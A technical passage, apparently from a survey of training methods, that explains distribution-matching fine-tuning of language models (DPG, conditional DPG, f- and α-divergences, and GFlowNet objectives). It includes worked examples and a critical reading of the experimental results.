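Korbak and colleagues measured the effect of adding the baseline to KL-adaptive DPG on ten tasks. Six tasks used the small GPT-2 and required every text to pass a check. The other four set target proportions for biographies, and two of these also had a strict topic requirement. Each text was 40 tokens long, each batch contained 512 texts, and a run took about five days on two Nvidia V100 processors.

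| Task | Control score, without → with baseline | Forward KL, without → with baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Contains "amazing" | 0.65 → 0.69 | 2.57 → 2.10 |
| Contains "WikiLeaks" | 0.75 → 0.77 | 3.22 → 2.21 |
| Science word list | 0.52 → 0.54 | 2.27 → 1.78 |
| Politics word list | 0.58 → 0.49 | 2.70 → 2.01 |
| Positive sentiment | 0.59 → 0.60 | 1.68 → 1.67 |
| Negative sentiment | 0.52 → 0.51 | 1.72 → 1.66 |
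| Half female | 0.80 → 0.81 | 0.74 → 0.33 |
| Four topics, 25% each | 0.92 → 0.95 | 0.53 → 0.30 |
| All sports, half female | 0.87 → 0.85 | 0.24 → 0.87 |
| All science, half female | 0.68 → 0.70 | 1.52 → 1.41 |

For the first six tasks, the control score is the share of texts that pass the check. For the other four, it runs from 0 to 1 and measures how close the averages are to those requested. The baseline improved the control score in seven of the ten tasks, mostly by a few points. The paper also claims a lower forward KL in all ten, but in its reported results forward KL fell in only nine and rose from 0.24 to 0.87 in the sports task. The divergence from the base model fell in every task.

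I would not put much weight on single entries in the last column. They are importance-sampling estimates, and some values in the same set of results are impossible. The base model's divergence from the "all science, half female" target is listed as 0.00, which would mean that it needed no training. A policy trained with a KL penalty is also listed at 0.00 on the "WikiLeaks" task, but only 68% of its texts contain the word, so its forward KL must be at least log(1/0.68), or about 0.39. The results have no error bars, though the paper describes the variation between seeds as negligible.

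The evidence from batch sizes is stronger. Korbak and colleagues repeated the "amazing" task and the four-topic task with batches of 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 texts. With the baseline and batches of 256, the policy needed a million samples before half of its texts contained "amazing". With batches of 2,048, it needed four million samples but only about half as many updates. Without the baseline, a policy trained on batches of 256 never reached one half. This fits the theory, since noise should do the most harm when batches are small. In separate runs with three seeds on two tasks, the variance of the gradient was also lower with the baseline.

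### A separate Z for each prompt

So far there has been one target and one Z. A model that translates, summarizes or answers questions has a different target for each prompt x:

p(y|x) = π₀(y|x)·v(y, x)/Z(x)

Z(x) is now the base model's pass rate on prompt x, which varies between prompts, so the learning rate can no longer compensate for it. Suppose the base model passes half the time on one prompt and once in a hundred on another. At the start, an acceptable text should have a weight of 2 on the first prompt and 100 on the second. If the program divides by the same constant for both, the harder prompt has a fiftieth of the influence of the easier one. A policy that could match every target would have the same optimum either way, but one with limited capacity and training would mostly learn the easy prompts.

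*Controlling Conditional Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting* (Korbak, Elsahar et al., 2022) introduced conditional DPG to deal with this. Each round samples 32 prompts, then 32 or 64 texts per prompt from the policy. The method estimates each prompt's Z(x) by averaging P/π_θ over that prompt's texts, then divides the prompt's weights by this estimate plus a small constant to prevent division by zero.

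Estimating Z(x) from the batch can hide the fact that the policy overproduces an output. With the earlier proposal that gave B 98% of the probability, a batch of only Bs put Z at 0.31 instead of 0.5. With the correct value, the baseline would push B down after such a batch, but with the batch's own estimate it doesn't. If there is a verifier, Z(x) can be estimated separately from the base model's pass rate before training starts, though this requires extra samples for every prompt.

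The experiments covered three kinds of task, each with 5,000 prompts for training and another 5,000 for evaluation. They all used small models, with T5-small for translation and summarization and the 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo for code.

In the translation task, T5 had to translate English number words into digits in French. It did this in 0.6% of its translations before training and about 70% afterwards. BLEU, a score for overlap with reference translations, hardly fell. A model trained with plain REINFORCE also met the digit requirement, but by appending strings of digits, and its BLEU score collapsed.

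For news summaries, the check required at least four named entities, such as people, places or organizations, all of which had to occur in the source article. The aim was to reduce invented facts, though the check doesn't test whether a summary's statements about those entities are true. Korbak and colleagues found that after conditional DPG, summaries contained more named entities, a larger share of which came from the article, and included more of the entities found in human-written summaries. ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with those human-written summaries, also rose, even though training never used them. This may be because, as the paper suggests, T5 originally mentioned too few entities.

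In the code experiments, GPT-Neo received a Python function's name and arguments and had to write the body. The share of functions that compiled rose from about 40% to about 65%. Compiling here means only that the syntax is valid, because defining a Python function does not run its body. A second experiment required code with no violations of PEP 8, the Python style guide. The base model averaged four violations per function. Violations fell, and more functions compiled as a side effect, since many style violations are also syntax errors.

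The comparison with a single constant Z supports the reasoning about prompts. Conditional DPG beat the constant-Z version by a wide margin in translation and summarization. In summarization, the constant-Z model began to drift away from its targets after about 500 of the 1,000 training epochs. The gap was much smaller on code, especially in the compilation task. Korbak and colleagues found that Z(x) varied less between prompts in the code tasks than in summarization, so a single constant was a better approximation there.

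As for forgetting, conditional DPG kept the average length of the functions and the size of their syntax trees close to the base model's. REINFORCE produced shorter functions, which leave less room for mistakes, and training with a KL penalty produced simple, repetitive ones. Across the tasks, conditional DPG also kept the frequencies of common and rare tokens close to the original. These results are encouraging, but they all come from the task the model was trained on. The paper has no test of other abilities, such as whether the T5 that learned to write digits could still summarize, so its evidence supports a narrower claim than its title makes.

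### Fine-tuning on filtered samples

If q stays fixed at the base model and the target is a filter, the weight of each text is

p(y)/q(y) = π₀(y)·v(y)/(Z·π₀(y)) = v(y)/Z

Wrong texts have weight zero and all acceptable texts have the same weight. The update then raises the log-probability of the acceptable texts, which is supervised fine-tuning on samples that passed the check. Kruszewski and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to rejection-sampling fine-tuning, a common way to train reasoning models. Khalifa and colleagues' experiment on the 4,600 texts that contained "amazing" is an example. Fine-tuning on filtered samples is therefore also distribution matching, and it minimizes the same forward KL as DPG but never improves the proposal.

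With many prompts, the equivalence depends on how the examples are weighted. If a developer draws 100 answers to every question and pools all the correct ones, a question the base model solves 50% of the time contributes about 50 examples, while one it solves 2% of the time contributes about two. Weighting all these examples equally repeats the constant-Z mistake. Dividing each example's weight by its question's pass rate restores the objective of conditional DPG.

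One can generate a fixed set of samples once, inspect it and reuse it, and policy drift never makes a weight large. But reuse leads to overfitting, and the number of draws needed per acceptable text never falls. If the base model passes once in a thousand attempts, a hundred acceptable texts take about 100,000 draws. A policy that passes half the time needs about 200, though its texts then need unequal weights to represent the target correctly.

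### When no sample carries weight

All these versions need some sampled texts with a positive score. Suppose the base model produces an acceptable text once in a million attempts. With batches of 512 texts, about one batch in 2,000 would contain such a text, and a run of 4,500 batches, the length in the baseline experiments, would contain about two. In all the other batches every P(y) is zero, so the update is zero, or pure noise if the program subtracts a baseline left over from an earlier success. The adaptive rule cannot help before the first success, because the estimate of Z is zero, its logarithm is undefined, and q remains the base model.

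The method can work for events that are merely rare. Khalifa and colleagues put the frequency of "Wikileaks" in GPT-2's texts at about 8 in 100,000, or about one text in every 24 batches of 512. By the end of the baseline experiments, about three quarters of the policy's texts contained the word. A few early samples with the word made later ones more likely, and the adaptive rule could then move q toward the target.

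With separate prompts the failure is harder to notice, because the overall pass rate can keep rising as the model improves on easier prompts, while the hardest ones contribute almost nothing. If a prompt has a pass rate of one in a thousand, 32 samples include an acceptable text only about 3% of the time, and otherwise the prompt leaves the model unchanged. When a sample does pass at the start of training, the estimate of Z(x) is 1/32, so the text gets a weight of 32 instead of 1,000. On average, the prompt has about 3% of the influence it should have under the objective.

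Although a tilt gives every text a positive score, a batch in which every text fails still gives no information about which way to update the model. The texts all have the same reward and, at the start of training, the same weight. A warm start can help, because the formula works with any q that covers the target, including a model already trained to produce a few acceptable texts.

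## Choosing the divergence to minimize

DPG minimizes the forward KL, one of many measures of how far a policy is from its target. Every divergence in this section is zero only when the policy and target are identical, so they would all lead to the same model given unlimited training and a policy that could represent any distribution. Go and colleagues give two reasons why the choice still matters. First, when the policy cannot represent the target, each divergence is minimized by a different policy. Second, the divergences produce different updates from the same batch of samples, and some of these updates are much noisier than others.

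The first reason is practical. A network has to approximate the target's sums over all continuations in a single pass. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) cites earlier proofs that, for some base models and quite simple verifiers, no autoregressive model can match the filtered target.

### Two imperfect policies

In the four-answer example with the tilted target at β = 0.2, suppose the network can reach only two policies. The narrow one almost always answers B. The broad one keeps the right answers in their correct proportions but is wrong a quarter of the time.

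| | A | B | C | D | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Total variation | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.007 | 0.596 | 0.298 | 0.099 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Broad | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.075 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.16 |

Total variation is again half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Jensen–Shannon divergence is the sum of the KL divergences of the policy and the target from their average, though many textbooks halve that sum. The narrow policy is closer to the target by reverse KL, and the broad policy is closer by the other three divergences.

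In both KL columns, one term accounts for most of the gap. The broad policy puts probability 0.25 on wrong answers, which adds 0.25 × log(0.25/0.0067) = 0.91 to its reverse KL. The narrow policy gives C a probability of only 0.01, which adds 0.298 × log(0.298/0.01) = 1.01 to its forward KL.

Reverse KL averages over the policy's own outputs, so an answer that the policy never gives contributes nothing. Forward KL averages over the target's outputs, so it penalizes a missing answer heavily and an extra wrong one fairly lightly. Reverse KL is therefore usually called "mode-seeking", because a policy can do well by covering one peak, or mode, of the target, and forward KL is called "mass-covering". These labels describe how the policy compromises when it cannot match the target exactly. If it can, matching the target gives a reverse KL of 0, lower than the narrow policy's 0.42.

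The narrow policy is better for someone who takes one answer without checking it, because it is right 99% of the time. If someone has a verifier, can sample twenty answers and happens to need D, the broad policy is better, because it produces D at least once with probability 79%, against 18% for the narrow policy.

### One gradient for all of them

An f-divergence starts from a convex function f with f(1) = 0 and averages it over the target:

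D_f(π_θ‖p) = Σ p(y)·f(π_θ(y)/p(y))

Because f is convex, this average cannot fall below f(1), which is zero. Choosing f(t) = −log t gives the forward KL, and f(t) = t·log t gives the reverse KL. The ratio is infinite for texts to which the target gives zero probability, so the full definition adds the policy's total probability on those texts, multiplied by f′(∞), the slope that f approaches for large t.

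To train with any of these, differentiate the sum. The p in front cancels the p inside the ratio:

∇D_f = Σ f′(π_θ(y)/p(y))·∇π_θ(y) = E over π_θ of f′(π_θ(y)/p(y))·∇log π_θ(y)

Go and colleagues call the resulting method f-DPG. Lowering the divergence means moving against this gradient, so the pseudo-reward is −f′(π_θ/p). The pseudocode in their paper omits the minus sign, so copying it literally would raise the divergence. The rest of the loop is the same as in DPG.

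In the table, w stands for p/π_θ, and a constant baseline shifts each pseudo-reward to zero where the policy matches the target.

| Divergence | f(t) | Pseudo-reward | w = 0 | w = 0.01 | w = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | −log t | w − 1 | −1 | −0.99 | +99 |
| Reverse KL | t·log t | log w | −∞ | −4.6 | +4.6 |
| Total variation | ½·abs(t − 1) | +0.5 if w > 1, −0.5 if w < 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
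| Jensen–Shannon | t·log(2t/(t+1)) + log(2/(t+1)) | log((1 + w)/2) | −0.69 | −0.68 | +3.9 |

With forward KL, a text that the policy produces far too rarely gets an enormous weight, so one such sample can dominate a batch. With reverse KL, the penalty for a text grows without limit as the target's probability for it approaches zero. Total variation uses only the sign of the error, so no single text can dominate, but even an almost perfect policy still receives full-size updates in both directions. The Jensen–Shannon pseudo-reward is bounded below, grows slowly for texts the policy produces too rarely, and fades to zero as the policy approaches the target.

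These values are per sample, so their effect also depends on how often the policy generates the text. Suppose the target gives an answer probability 0.3 and the policy's probability for it has fallen to 0.001, so that w = 300. Multiplying each pseudo-reward by 0.001 gives the answer's average pull on the policy, which is 0.30 for forward KL, 0.006 for reverse KL, 0.005 for Jensen–Shannon and 0.0005 for total variation. Only forward KL still pulls strongly toward an answer that the policy has nearly lost, but that pull comes from about one sample in a thousand, with a pseudo-reward of 299. The large weights that make forward KL cover the target therefore also make it noisy. Jensen–Shannon recovers such an answer about as slowly as reverse KL does. Its advantage over reverse KL is that it limits the penalty on text to which the policy gives far more probability than the target does.

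An error in the estimate of Z rescales w, and the effect depends on the divergence. For forward KL, it only rescales the gradient, and for reverse KL, it only adds a constant that the baseline removes. For the other two, it can change which texts count as too frequent. On a task with a known Z, Go and colleagues found that their running estimates converged to the true value and that training with the true value instead made no significant difference.

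### What a KL penalty minimizes

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is the same as minimizing the reverse KL to the tilted distribution. The identity that showed the tilt to be the optimum proves this too, once we rearrange it and apply it to the policy:

KL(π_θ‖p) = log Z − (1/β)·E[r(y) − β·log(π_θ(y)/π₀(y))]

Since Z doesn't depend on θ, any change to θ that raises the penalized reward lowers the reverse KL by a proportional amount. Korbak and colleagues published this equivalence in 2022. Both objectives give the same ranking of all policies, so the equivalence holds even for a network that can never match the tilted distribution.

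The two policies above confirm the ranking. The narrow policy has a reward of 0.99 and a penalty of 0.2 × 1.06 for its divergence from the base model, which leaves 0.78. The broad policy has a reward of 0.75 and a penalty of 0.2 × 0.13, which leaves 0.72.

The result applies to much of current practice. Dymetman notes that group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the dominant algorithm for training reasoning models, optimizes this objective when used with its KL penalty. Trajectory balance, a GFlowNet objective, also minimizes reverse KL when it trains on the policy's own samples.

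Whether reverse KL favors the narrow policy depends on β. The proof shows that the difference between two policies' reverse KLs is the difference between their divergences from the base model, minus 1/β times the difference between their success rates. For narrow minus broad, this is 0.93 − 0.24/β, so the broad policy is closer to the target when β is above about 0.26. Below that, the narrow policy's 24-point advantage in accuracy outweighs its larger divergence from the base model. A developer who reduces β to get closer to the filter, which keeps all the right answers in proportion, may therefore get a policy that keeps only one of them.

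Dymetman demonstrates this in a model small enough for exact calculation. Each text has three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and a text is valid if its first and last tokens match. Nine of the 27 possible texts are valid, and the base model produces a valid one about 35% of the time. The policy's third token can depend only on the second, not directly on the first token it should match, so the policy cannot represent the filtered target.

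KL-penalized training at β = 0.2 put 97% of the probability on the three texts that repeat a single token throughout. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on just one of them. As β shrank further, the policy's entropy fell to about 0.04, compared with 2.0 for the filtered target, and its total variation distance from that target settled near 0.67, although a policy of the same restricted form can reach about 0.37. The pattern held across different random base models.

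The policy that scores best on the penalized objective is a poor match for the target by every measure of closeness. But the policy with the lowest forward KL produces valid texts only 39% of the time, four percentage points more than with no training. When the network cannot represent the target, preserving coverage by minimizing forward KL can mean losing almost all of the desired improvement.

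### Hard filters and the α-divergences

A small β is meant to approximate the filter, but reverse KL cannot be used to target the filter directly. The filtered target gives A probability zero, so a policy that answers A with any probability ε > 0 adds a term ε·log(ε/0), which is infinite. A softmax model always gives A some probability, so its divergence from the filter is infinite even if it errs only once in a trillion attempts. The objective therefore cannot rank these policies.

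Even the tilt fails this test. At β = 0.2, it differs from the filter by 0.7% of its probability, and the forward KL from filter to tilt is just 0.007, but the reverse KL is infinite. Dymetman shows that the forward KL goes to zero as β shrinks, while the reverse KL stays infinite at every β above zero. KL-penalized training avoids this problem by always leaving wrong answers some probability.

Kruszewski and colleagues instead keep the filter as the target and change the divergence. The α-divergences are a family of f-divergences with

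f(t) = (t^α − α·t − (1 − α)) / (α·(α − 1))

As α goes to 0 they become the forward KL, and as α goes to 1 they become the reverse KL. At α = 0.5 the result is, up to a constant factor, the squared Hellinger distance. The pseudo-reward is

((p/π_θ)^(1−α) − 1) / (1 − α)

A wrong answer gets −1/(1 − α), which is −1 for forward KL, −2 at α = 0.5 and −1,000 at α = 0.999. The penalty is finite for every α below 1, so the filter is a usable target. In training, Kruszewski and colleagues drop the constant factor 1/(1 − α) and cap what is left:

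min((p/π_θ)^(1−α) − 1, M), with M = 10

At α = 0, the cap takes effect once an answer's target probability is 11 times its probability under the policy. At α = 0.5, this ratio must reach 121, because its square root is taken before the cap is applied. Without the cap, training was unstable for α of about 0.5 and below.

When α is close to 1, the exponent makes the ratio nearly the same for all right answers. At α = 0.999, the ratio raised to the exponent is 100^0.001 = 1.005 for a right answer that the policy produces a hundred times too rarely, 0.995 for one that it produces a hundred times too often, and 0 for a wrong answer. These values are almost identical to the verifier's ones and zeros, so the method becomes practically the same as REINFORCE.

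A formula in the same paper shows what happens in between. If s is the policy's pass rate and π_A is the policy restricted to right answers and renormalized, then

D_α(π_θ‖p) = (1 − s^α)/(α·(1 − α)) + s^α·D_α(π_A‖p)

The first term penalizes wrong answers, and the second penalizes the wrong proportions among right ones. For the broad policy the second term is zero, since its right answers are in exactly the target's proportions. With the filter as the target, the two policies compare as follows:

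| Policy | α → 0 (forward KL) | α = 0.5 | α = 0.9 | α → 1 (reverse KL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.54 | ∞ |
| Broad | 0.29 | 0.54 | 2.53 | ∞ |

The order changes just above α = 0.5. As α approaches 1, the penalty for wrong answers grows without limit while the penalty for wrong proportions stays bounded, so the pass rate eventually determines every comparison. In Lean theorem proving with a 7-billion-parameter model, raising α did increase single-attempt accuracy and reduce variety.

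### The 2023 experiments

Go and colleagues compared the four divergences in the earlier table on thirteen tasks. Most of the tasks used GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The tasks covered positive sentiment, the presence of a given word, gender balance among scientists, the tone of text about religious groups, summaries that include named entities from the source, and Python code that compiles. For each trained policy, they estimated all four divergences from the target, regardless of which one the policy was trained to minimize.

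On the sentiment task, minimizing reverse KL gave by far the lowest reverse KL, as one would expect, but it failed to lower the other three divergences. The other methods lowered all four. The reverse-KL policy also had the most positive texts and the lowest entropy. The tilt was strong, and the outcome resembles the narrow policy.

Elsewhere the expectation mostly failed. On the word tasks, every alternative came closer to the target than forward KL did, even when forward KL was the measure. The four words were all rare, and the most common, "amazing", appeared in about one text in a thousand. Forward KL probably did worse because its pseudo-reward was the noisiest, and an objective that describes the desired compromise perfectly is still of little use if the sampled gradient is too noisy to follow.

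| Trained with | Word tasks: texts with the word | Sentiment: entropy | Sentiment: Self-BLEU | Sentiment: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 45% | 159 | 0.62 | 58.9 |
| Total variation | 60% | 158 | 0.65 | 59.5 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 66% | 158 | 0.64 | 59.7 |
| Reverse KL | 60% | 151 | 0.70 | 53.2 |

Self-BLEU measures how much a model's texts overlap with each other, so a higher value means less variety. Perplexity here measures how poorly a separate language model predicts the texts, and a lower value suggests more fluent writing. Reverse KL gave the most fluent and the most repetitive sentiment texts. In the word tasks, the paper reports no significant difference in variety. The averages for those tasks have standard deviations of 9 to 20 points, so the gap between forward KL and the other three divergences is more convincing than the order of those three.

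Total variation did badly on the task of making text about Muslims as respectful as text about Christians, where the model started close to the target. As the pseudo-reward table would suggest, training still pushed the model at full size in both directions, so the pushes were mostly noise and the model did not reach the best result.

Jensen–Shannon seldom scored highest or lowest on any measure, but no other method beat it on both alignment and diversity in any task where the paper compared the two. It also came closer to the target than forward KL in summarization and code. Go and colleagues call it a reasonable default, and the evidence supports that for models and tasks like theirs.

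The team tuned the hyperparameters on forward KL and reused them for the other methods. This should have favored forward KL, which makes its poor result more striking. However, every method sampled from the current policy, so the comparison leaves out the adaptive proposal that Khalifa and colleagues had used with forward KL. That proposal can reduce the kind of noise that seems to have hurt forward KL here. Larger batches did reduce the noise, but forward KL still came last with 2,048 texts per batch.

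### When the policy can represent the target

These results don't show whether the divergences differed because of where their minima lie or because of how training went. Go and colleagues separated the two explanations in an ablation, training a GPT-2 already fine-tuned on film reviews to match the original GPT-2. The two models have the same architecture, so the policy can represent the target exactly and every divergence has the same minimum.

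Forward KL still made slow progress, and its total variation distance from the target even increased. A bad compromise cannot explain this case, which leaves the noise as the remaining explanation. With reverse KL, entropy dropped sharply at first but then recovered as the policy covered the rest of the distribution. The trained models also regained much of the original model's ability to summarize news articles, which the film reviews had damaged, even though the training used no summaries.

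Reverse KL can fail even when the network is large enough. Dymetman repeated the three-token experiment with a policy that could represent the filtered target, and for small β exact gradient descent from the base model still collapsed. Early in training, the steep gradient toward valid texts pulled the policy into a few of them. This result is compatible with the GPT-2 finding because ordinary GPT-2 is a smooth target with no sharp line between valid and invalid texts, whereas a strong tilt by a verifier makes valid texts vastly more probable than invalid ones.

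### Larger models

Go and colleagues also ran the sentiment task on GPT-2 models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. Larger models produced more positive texts with every divergence, but the methods ranked in roughly the same order. They suggest that this will carry over to still larger models, but they are extrapolating from one task and one family of models, all small by current standards.

Later work tests other divergences on larger models, but usually for a different purpose. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and database queries. They kept the reward but replaced the usual KL penalty with a forward-KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty toward the base model. Before training, they sampled answers to every question to find those the model already answered almost perfectly. They applied the penalty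 only to these questions, using stored answers from the base model, and trained on the rest with the reward and no penalty.

Li and colleagues report that this beat GRPO both on the first attempt and on pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Models trained with a reverse-KL penalty, or with none, could still solve only about 85% of the problems they had solved before.

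This is encouraging for mass-covering divergences, but it doesn't test f-DPG, because changing the penalty changes the target. In the four-answer example, a forward-KL penalty with weight 0.2 on every question would give an optimum with 9% wrong answers, compared with 0.7% for the ordinary penalty. The method also rehearses old answers on selected questions, which may account for part of the gain. Li and colleagues go too far when they write that reverse KL in theory forces the policy onto a single solution. The exact optimum is the tilt, which keeps every right answer, so the theory predicts narrowing only for policies that can't reach that optimum.

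*Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) gives a different argument for forward KL. A reverse-KL penalty strongly discourages any solution that the base model almost never produces, which limits what training can discover. The paper therefore combines a forward-KL penalty with a reference policy reweighted by reward. *f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026) derives training objectives from several f-divergences and reports better results than GRPO on mathematics, with models of up to 7 billion parameters. It explicitly does not try to identify a best divergence.

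DPG minimizes forward KL without samples from the target by applying importance weights to samples from a proposal. This shows that a common argument for staying with reverse KL, that forward KL requires target samples, is too strong. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) makes this argument and calls such sampling intractable. The variance of the weights is still a serious problem, as the GPT-2 experiments showed, but developers can reduce it with caps, baselines and better proposals.

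Kruszewski and colleagues come closest to a direct test on a larger model, because they hold the filtered target fixed and vary only α. But they used one base model and one task, and they can't tell whether α acts through the location of the minimum or through the course of training. To distinguish the two, they propose starting with a low α and raising it gradually. If the final policy retains more variety than one trained at high α throughout, the course of training matters, but if both end up equally narrow, the location of the minimum is the more likely explanation.

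## GFlowNet training objectives for language models

DPG and f-DPG estimate the gradient of a divergence, so they must either sample from the policy or use importance weights to correct for sampling from another distribution. Generative flow network (GFlowNet) training instead uses an equation that holds for every text when the policy matches the target. It reduces the error in that equation on whatever texts are available.

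GFlowNets were invented to design molecules, where chemists want many different candidates, not only the highest-scoring one. The network builds an object step by step and should produce each finished object with probability proportional to its unnormalized score. GFlowNet papers call this score the reward, but we continue to call it P and use r for the reward inside the tilt.

### Text as a flow

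*Trajectory balance* (2022) compares building an object step by step to water running through pipes. Unfinished objects are junctions, and the amount of water that reaches a finished object should equal its score. A molecule can be assembled in several orders, so several pipes can lead to the same junction. For text written from left to right, the junctions are prefixes. Each nonempty prefix has exactly one parent, the same prefix without its last token, so the pipes form a tree.

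The flow F(s) through a prefix s is the sum of P over all finished texts that begin with s. The flow through the empty text is therefore Z. The correct probability for the next token is the flow through the prefix extended by that token, divided by the flow through the current prefix.

In the four-answer example with the tilt at β = 0.2, the scores of A, B, C and D are 0.5, 44.5, 22.3 and 7.4, which sum to 74.7. Suppose again that each answer has two tokens, that A and C share a first token, and that B and D share another. Then 22.8 units flow through the A/C token and 51.9 through the B/D token, so the policy should start with the A/C token about 30% of the time (22.8/74.7). The flow F(s) is π₀(s) times the factor ψ(s) from the first section, so computing it requires the same intractable sum over continuations. GFlowNet objectives either avoid this sum or train a network to estimate it.

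### Trajectory balance

If the policy matches the target, then log π_θ(y) = log P(y) − log Z for every text. Trajectory balance moves everything to one side and squares it:

δ(y) = log Z_θ + log π_θ(y) − log P(y), loss = δ(y)²

For the reward-tilted distribution, the residual δ is log Z_θ + log π_θ(y) − log π₀(y) − r(y)/β. Z_θ estimates the partition function, and the program can train it along with the policy. If the loss is zero for every text, then π_θ = P/Z_θ, and Z_θ must equal Z because the policy's probabilities sum to 1. Whitammer and colleagues prove this for the general case, where the equation also includes a backward policy, which gives the probability of each construction order given the finished object. A text has only one construction order, so its backward probability is 1.

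The logarithm requires P to be positive. A strict filter gives wrong answers a score of zero, so trajectory balance needs either a tilt or a small constant added to P. At β = 0.2, log Z is 4.31 and the residuals are as follows:

| Answer | Policy = base model, log Z_θ = 0 | Policy = base model, log Z_θ = 4.31 | Policy = target, log Z_θ = 4.31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +4.31 | 0 |
| B, C, D | −5 | −0.69 | 0 |

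With the true Z, the residual is the logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the target's. Its magnitude is 4.31 for A, about log 75, because A has to become 75 times rarer to match the target. The right answers have to become about twice as common, so their residuals have a magnitude of about log 2, or 0.69.

The gradient of δ²/2 is δ·∇log π_θ, so training lowers the probability of texts with positive residuals and raises that of texts with negative ones. If the samples come from the policy, the first two columns give the same expected update, even though one acts only on right answers and the other mostly on A. They differ only by a constant, which acts as a baseline in on-policy training. With one logit per answer, a step of size 1 on δ²/2 changes the logits of A, B, C and D by −1.25, +0.75, +0.375 and +0.125, five times the first REINFORCE step.

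The choice of log Z_θ affects the gradient noise. The variance of a single sample's gradient, summed over the four logits, is 9.0 when log Z_θ is 0 and 1.3 when it is 4.31.

### Balance at unfinished prefixes

Trajectory balance gives one number for a whole text, which says nothing about which tokens were at fault. Detailed balance applies the flow equation to each step from a prefix s to the next prefix s′:

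log F(s) + log π_θ(s′ | s) − log F(s′) = 0

The flow at the end of the text is the score P(y). If the flows are correct, the residuals of the steps add up to the residual for the whole text. The table shows these residuals for the base model, apart from small rounding differences.

| Answer | First token | Second token | Whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.76 | +3.56 | +4.31 |
| B | −0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |
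| C | +0.76 | −1.44 | −0.69 |
| D | −0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |

The first token of C, which it shares with A, should fall from 65% to 30%, and its second token should become more likely. When C is sampled, detailed balance moves both probabilities in the right direction, while trajectory balance raises both. Under trajectory balance, the first token still becomes less likely on average because the policy also samples A.

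The flows are unknown, so a network must learn F(s) for every prefix from the prefixes that follow it. *GFlowNet Foundations* (2021) notes that a mismatch at the end of a text then takes many updates to affect the estimates for early tokens, as in temporal-difference learning, a reinforcement learning method that also updates each estimate from the next one.

Whitammer and colleagues compared trajectory balance with flow matching, the original GFlowNet objective, which is equivalent to detailed balance on a tree. They trained a small transformer to write strings of 120 bits in chunks of 1 to 10 bits. Flow matching improved with larger chunks and fewer steps, but trajectory balance gave the best match between probability and score at every chunk size. They also tested short protein sequences, scored by a classifier's estimate of antimicrobial activity. The best hundred of 2,048 samples averaged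 0.85 with trajectory balance and 0.78 with flow matching, and the trajectory balance samples were more varied. However, a loss computed from a whole sequence is noisy, and Whitammer and colleagues name gradient variance as a possible weakness.

Subtrajectory balance is a compromise between detailed balance and trajectory balance. It applies the equation between any prefix and a later one, which gives detailed balance when the stretch is a single step and trajectory balance when it is the whole text. Short stretches locate errors more precisely, while long ones carry information from the end of the text to the beginning in one update.

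Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models*, adapt this objective to language models without a separate network for the flows. They treat every prefix as a text that could end there. The flow from a prefix into its finished version is F(s)·π_θ(stop | s), and at the target this must equal the score of the finished version, so

F(s) = P(s, stop) / π_θ(stop | s)

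The policy already outputs a stop probability, so this expression can replace F everywhere. Suppose ending at a prefix has a score of 0.02 and the policy stops there 10% of the time. The implied flow is 0.02/0.1 = 0.2. The policy gives the next token a probability of 0.5, so the flow after that token should be 0.1. If the score and stop probability at the longer prefix imply a flow of only 0.05, the residual is log(0.1/0.05) = 0.69, and training lowers that token's probability or adjusts the two stop probabilities. Hu and colleagues sum the squared residuals with equal weight over all pairs of prefixes, or 5,050 pairs for a 100-token text. The log of the implied flow at the empty prefix gives log Z.

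This method needs a meaningful score for a text cut off at any point. Hu and colleagues have such a score because they train a model to write hidden text between a given beginning and end, and the base model can score the end after any amount of hidden text. A verifier that rejects every unfinished answer is less useful. At the start of training, when the policy is the base model, the implied flow through each unfinished prefix is π₀(s), which contains no information about which prefixes lead to right answers. The residual is nonzero only between a prefix and a complete right answer, where it always equals −5, as in trajectory balance with log Z_θ = 0.

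### Learned and batch-estimated Z

With a single target, log Z_θ can be one trainable number. The loss is quadratic in it, so each gradient step moves it part of the way toward r/β − log(π_θ/π₀), the value that would make the current text's residual zero. log Z_θ is therefore a moving average of these values. Whitammer and colleagues found that log Z_θ needed a higher learning rate than the policy. In their experiments on a grid, they used 0.1 for log Z_θ and 0.001 for the policy.

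A model that answers many prompts has a different Z(x) for each. *FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) trains a small three-layer network to predict log Z(x) from the language model's internal representation of the prompt. Unlike the policy, which starts from a model that already works well, this network starts from random parameters.

The alternative is to sample several answers to each prompt and average their estimates of log Z. Suppose the base model produces A, A, B and C. Their estimates are 0, 0, 5 and 5, so log Z_θ becomes 2.5 and the residuals are +2.5, +2.5, −2.5 and −2.5. This average minimizes the squared loss on the batch, and the remaining loss is the variance of the estimates. *GFlowNets and variational inference* (Whitammer, Lahlou and colleagues, 2022) traces this log-variance loss, also known as VarGrad, to a 2020 paper by Richter and colleagues.

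The batch average is a poor estimate of log Z early in training. On policy, its expected value is log Z − KL(π_θ‖p), which is 4.31 − 1.81 = 2.5 at the start. Used as a baseline, though, it does nearly as well as the true log Z. With a large batch, its gradient variance is 1.7, compared with 1.3 for the true value, and the gap closes as the policy approaches the target. The average also needs no extra network, and algorithms such as GRPO already sample a group of answers to each prompt.

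As with DPG, a group of answers that all fail has no effect at the start of training, because all the residuals are 0. If log Z_θ were learned instead and had reached 4.31 from earlier batches, the update would still lower the probability of every answer in the group.

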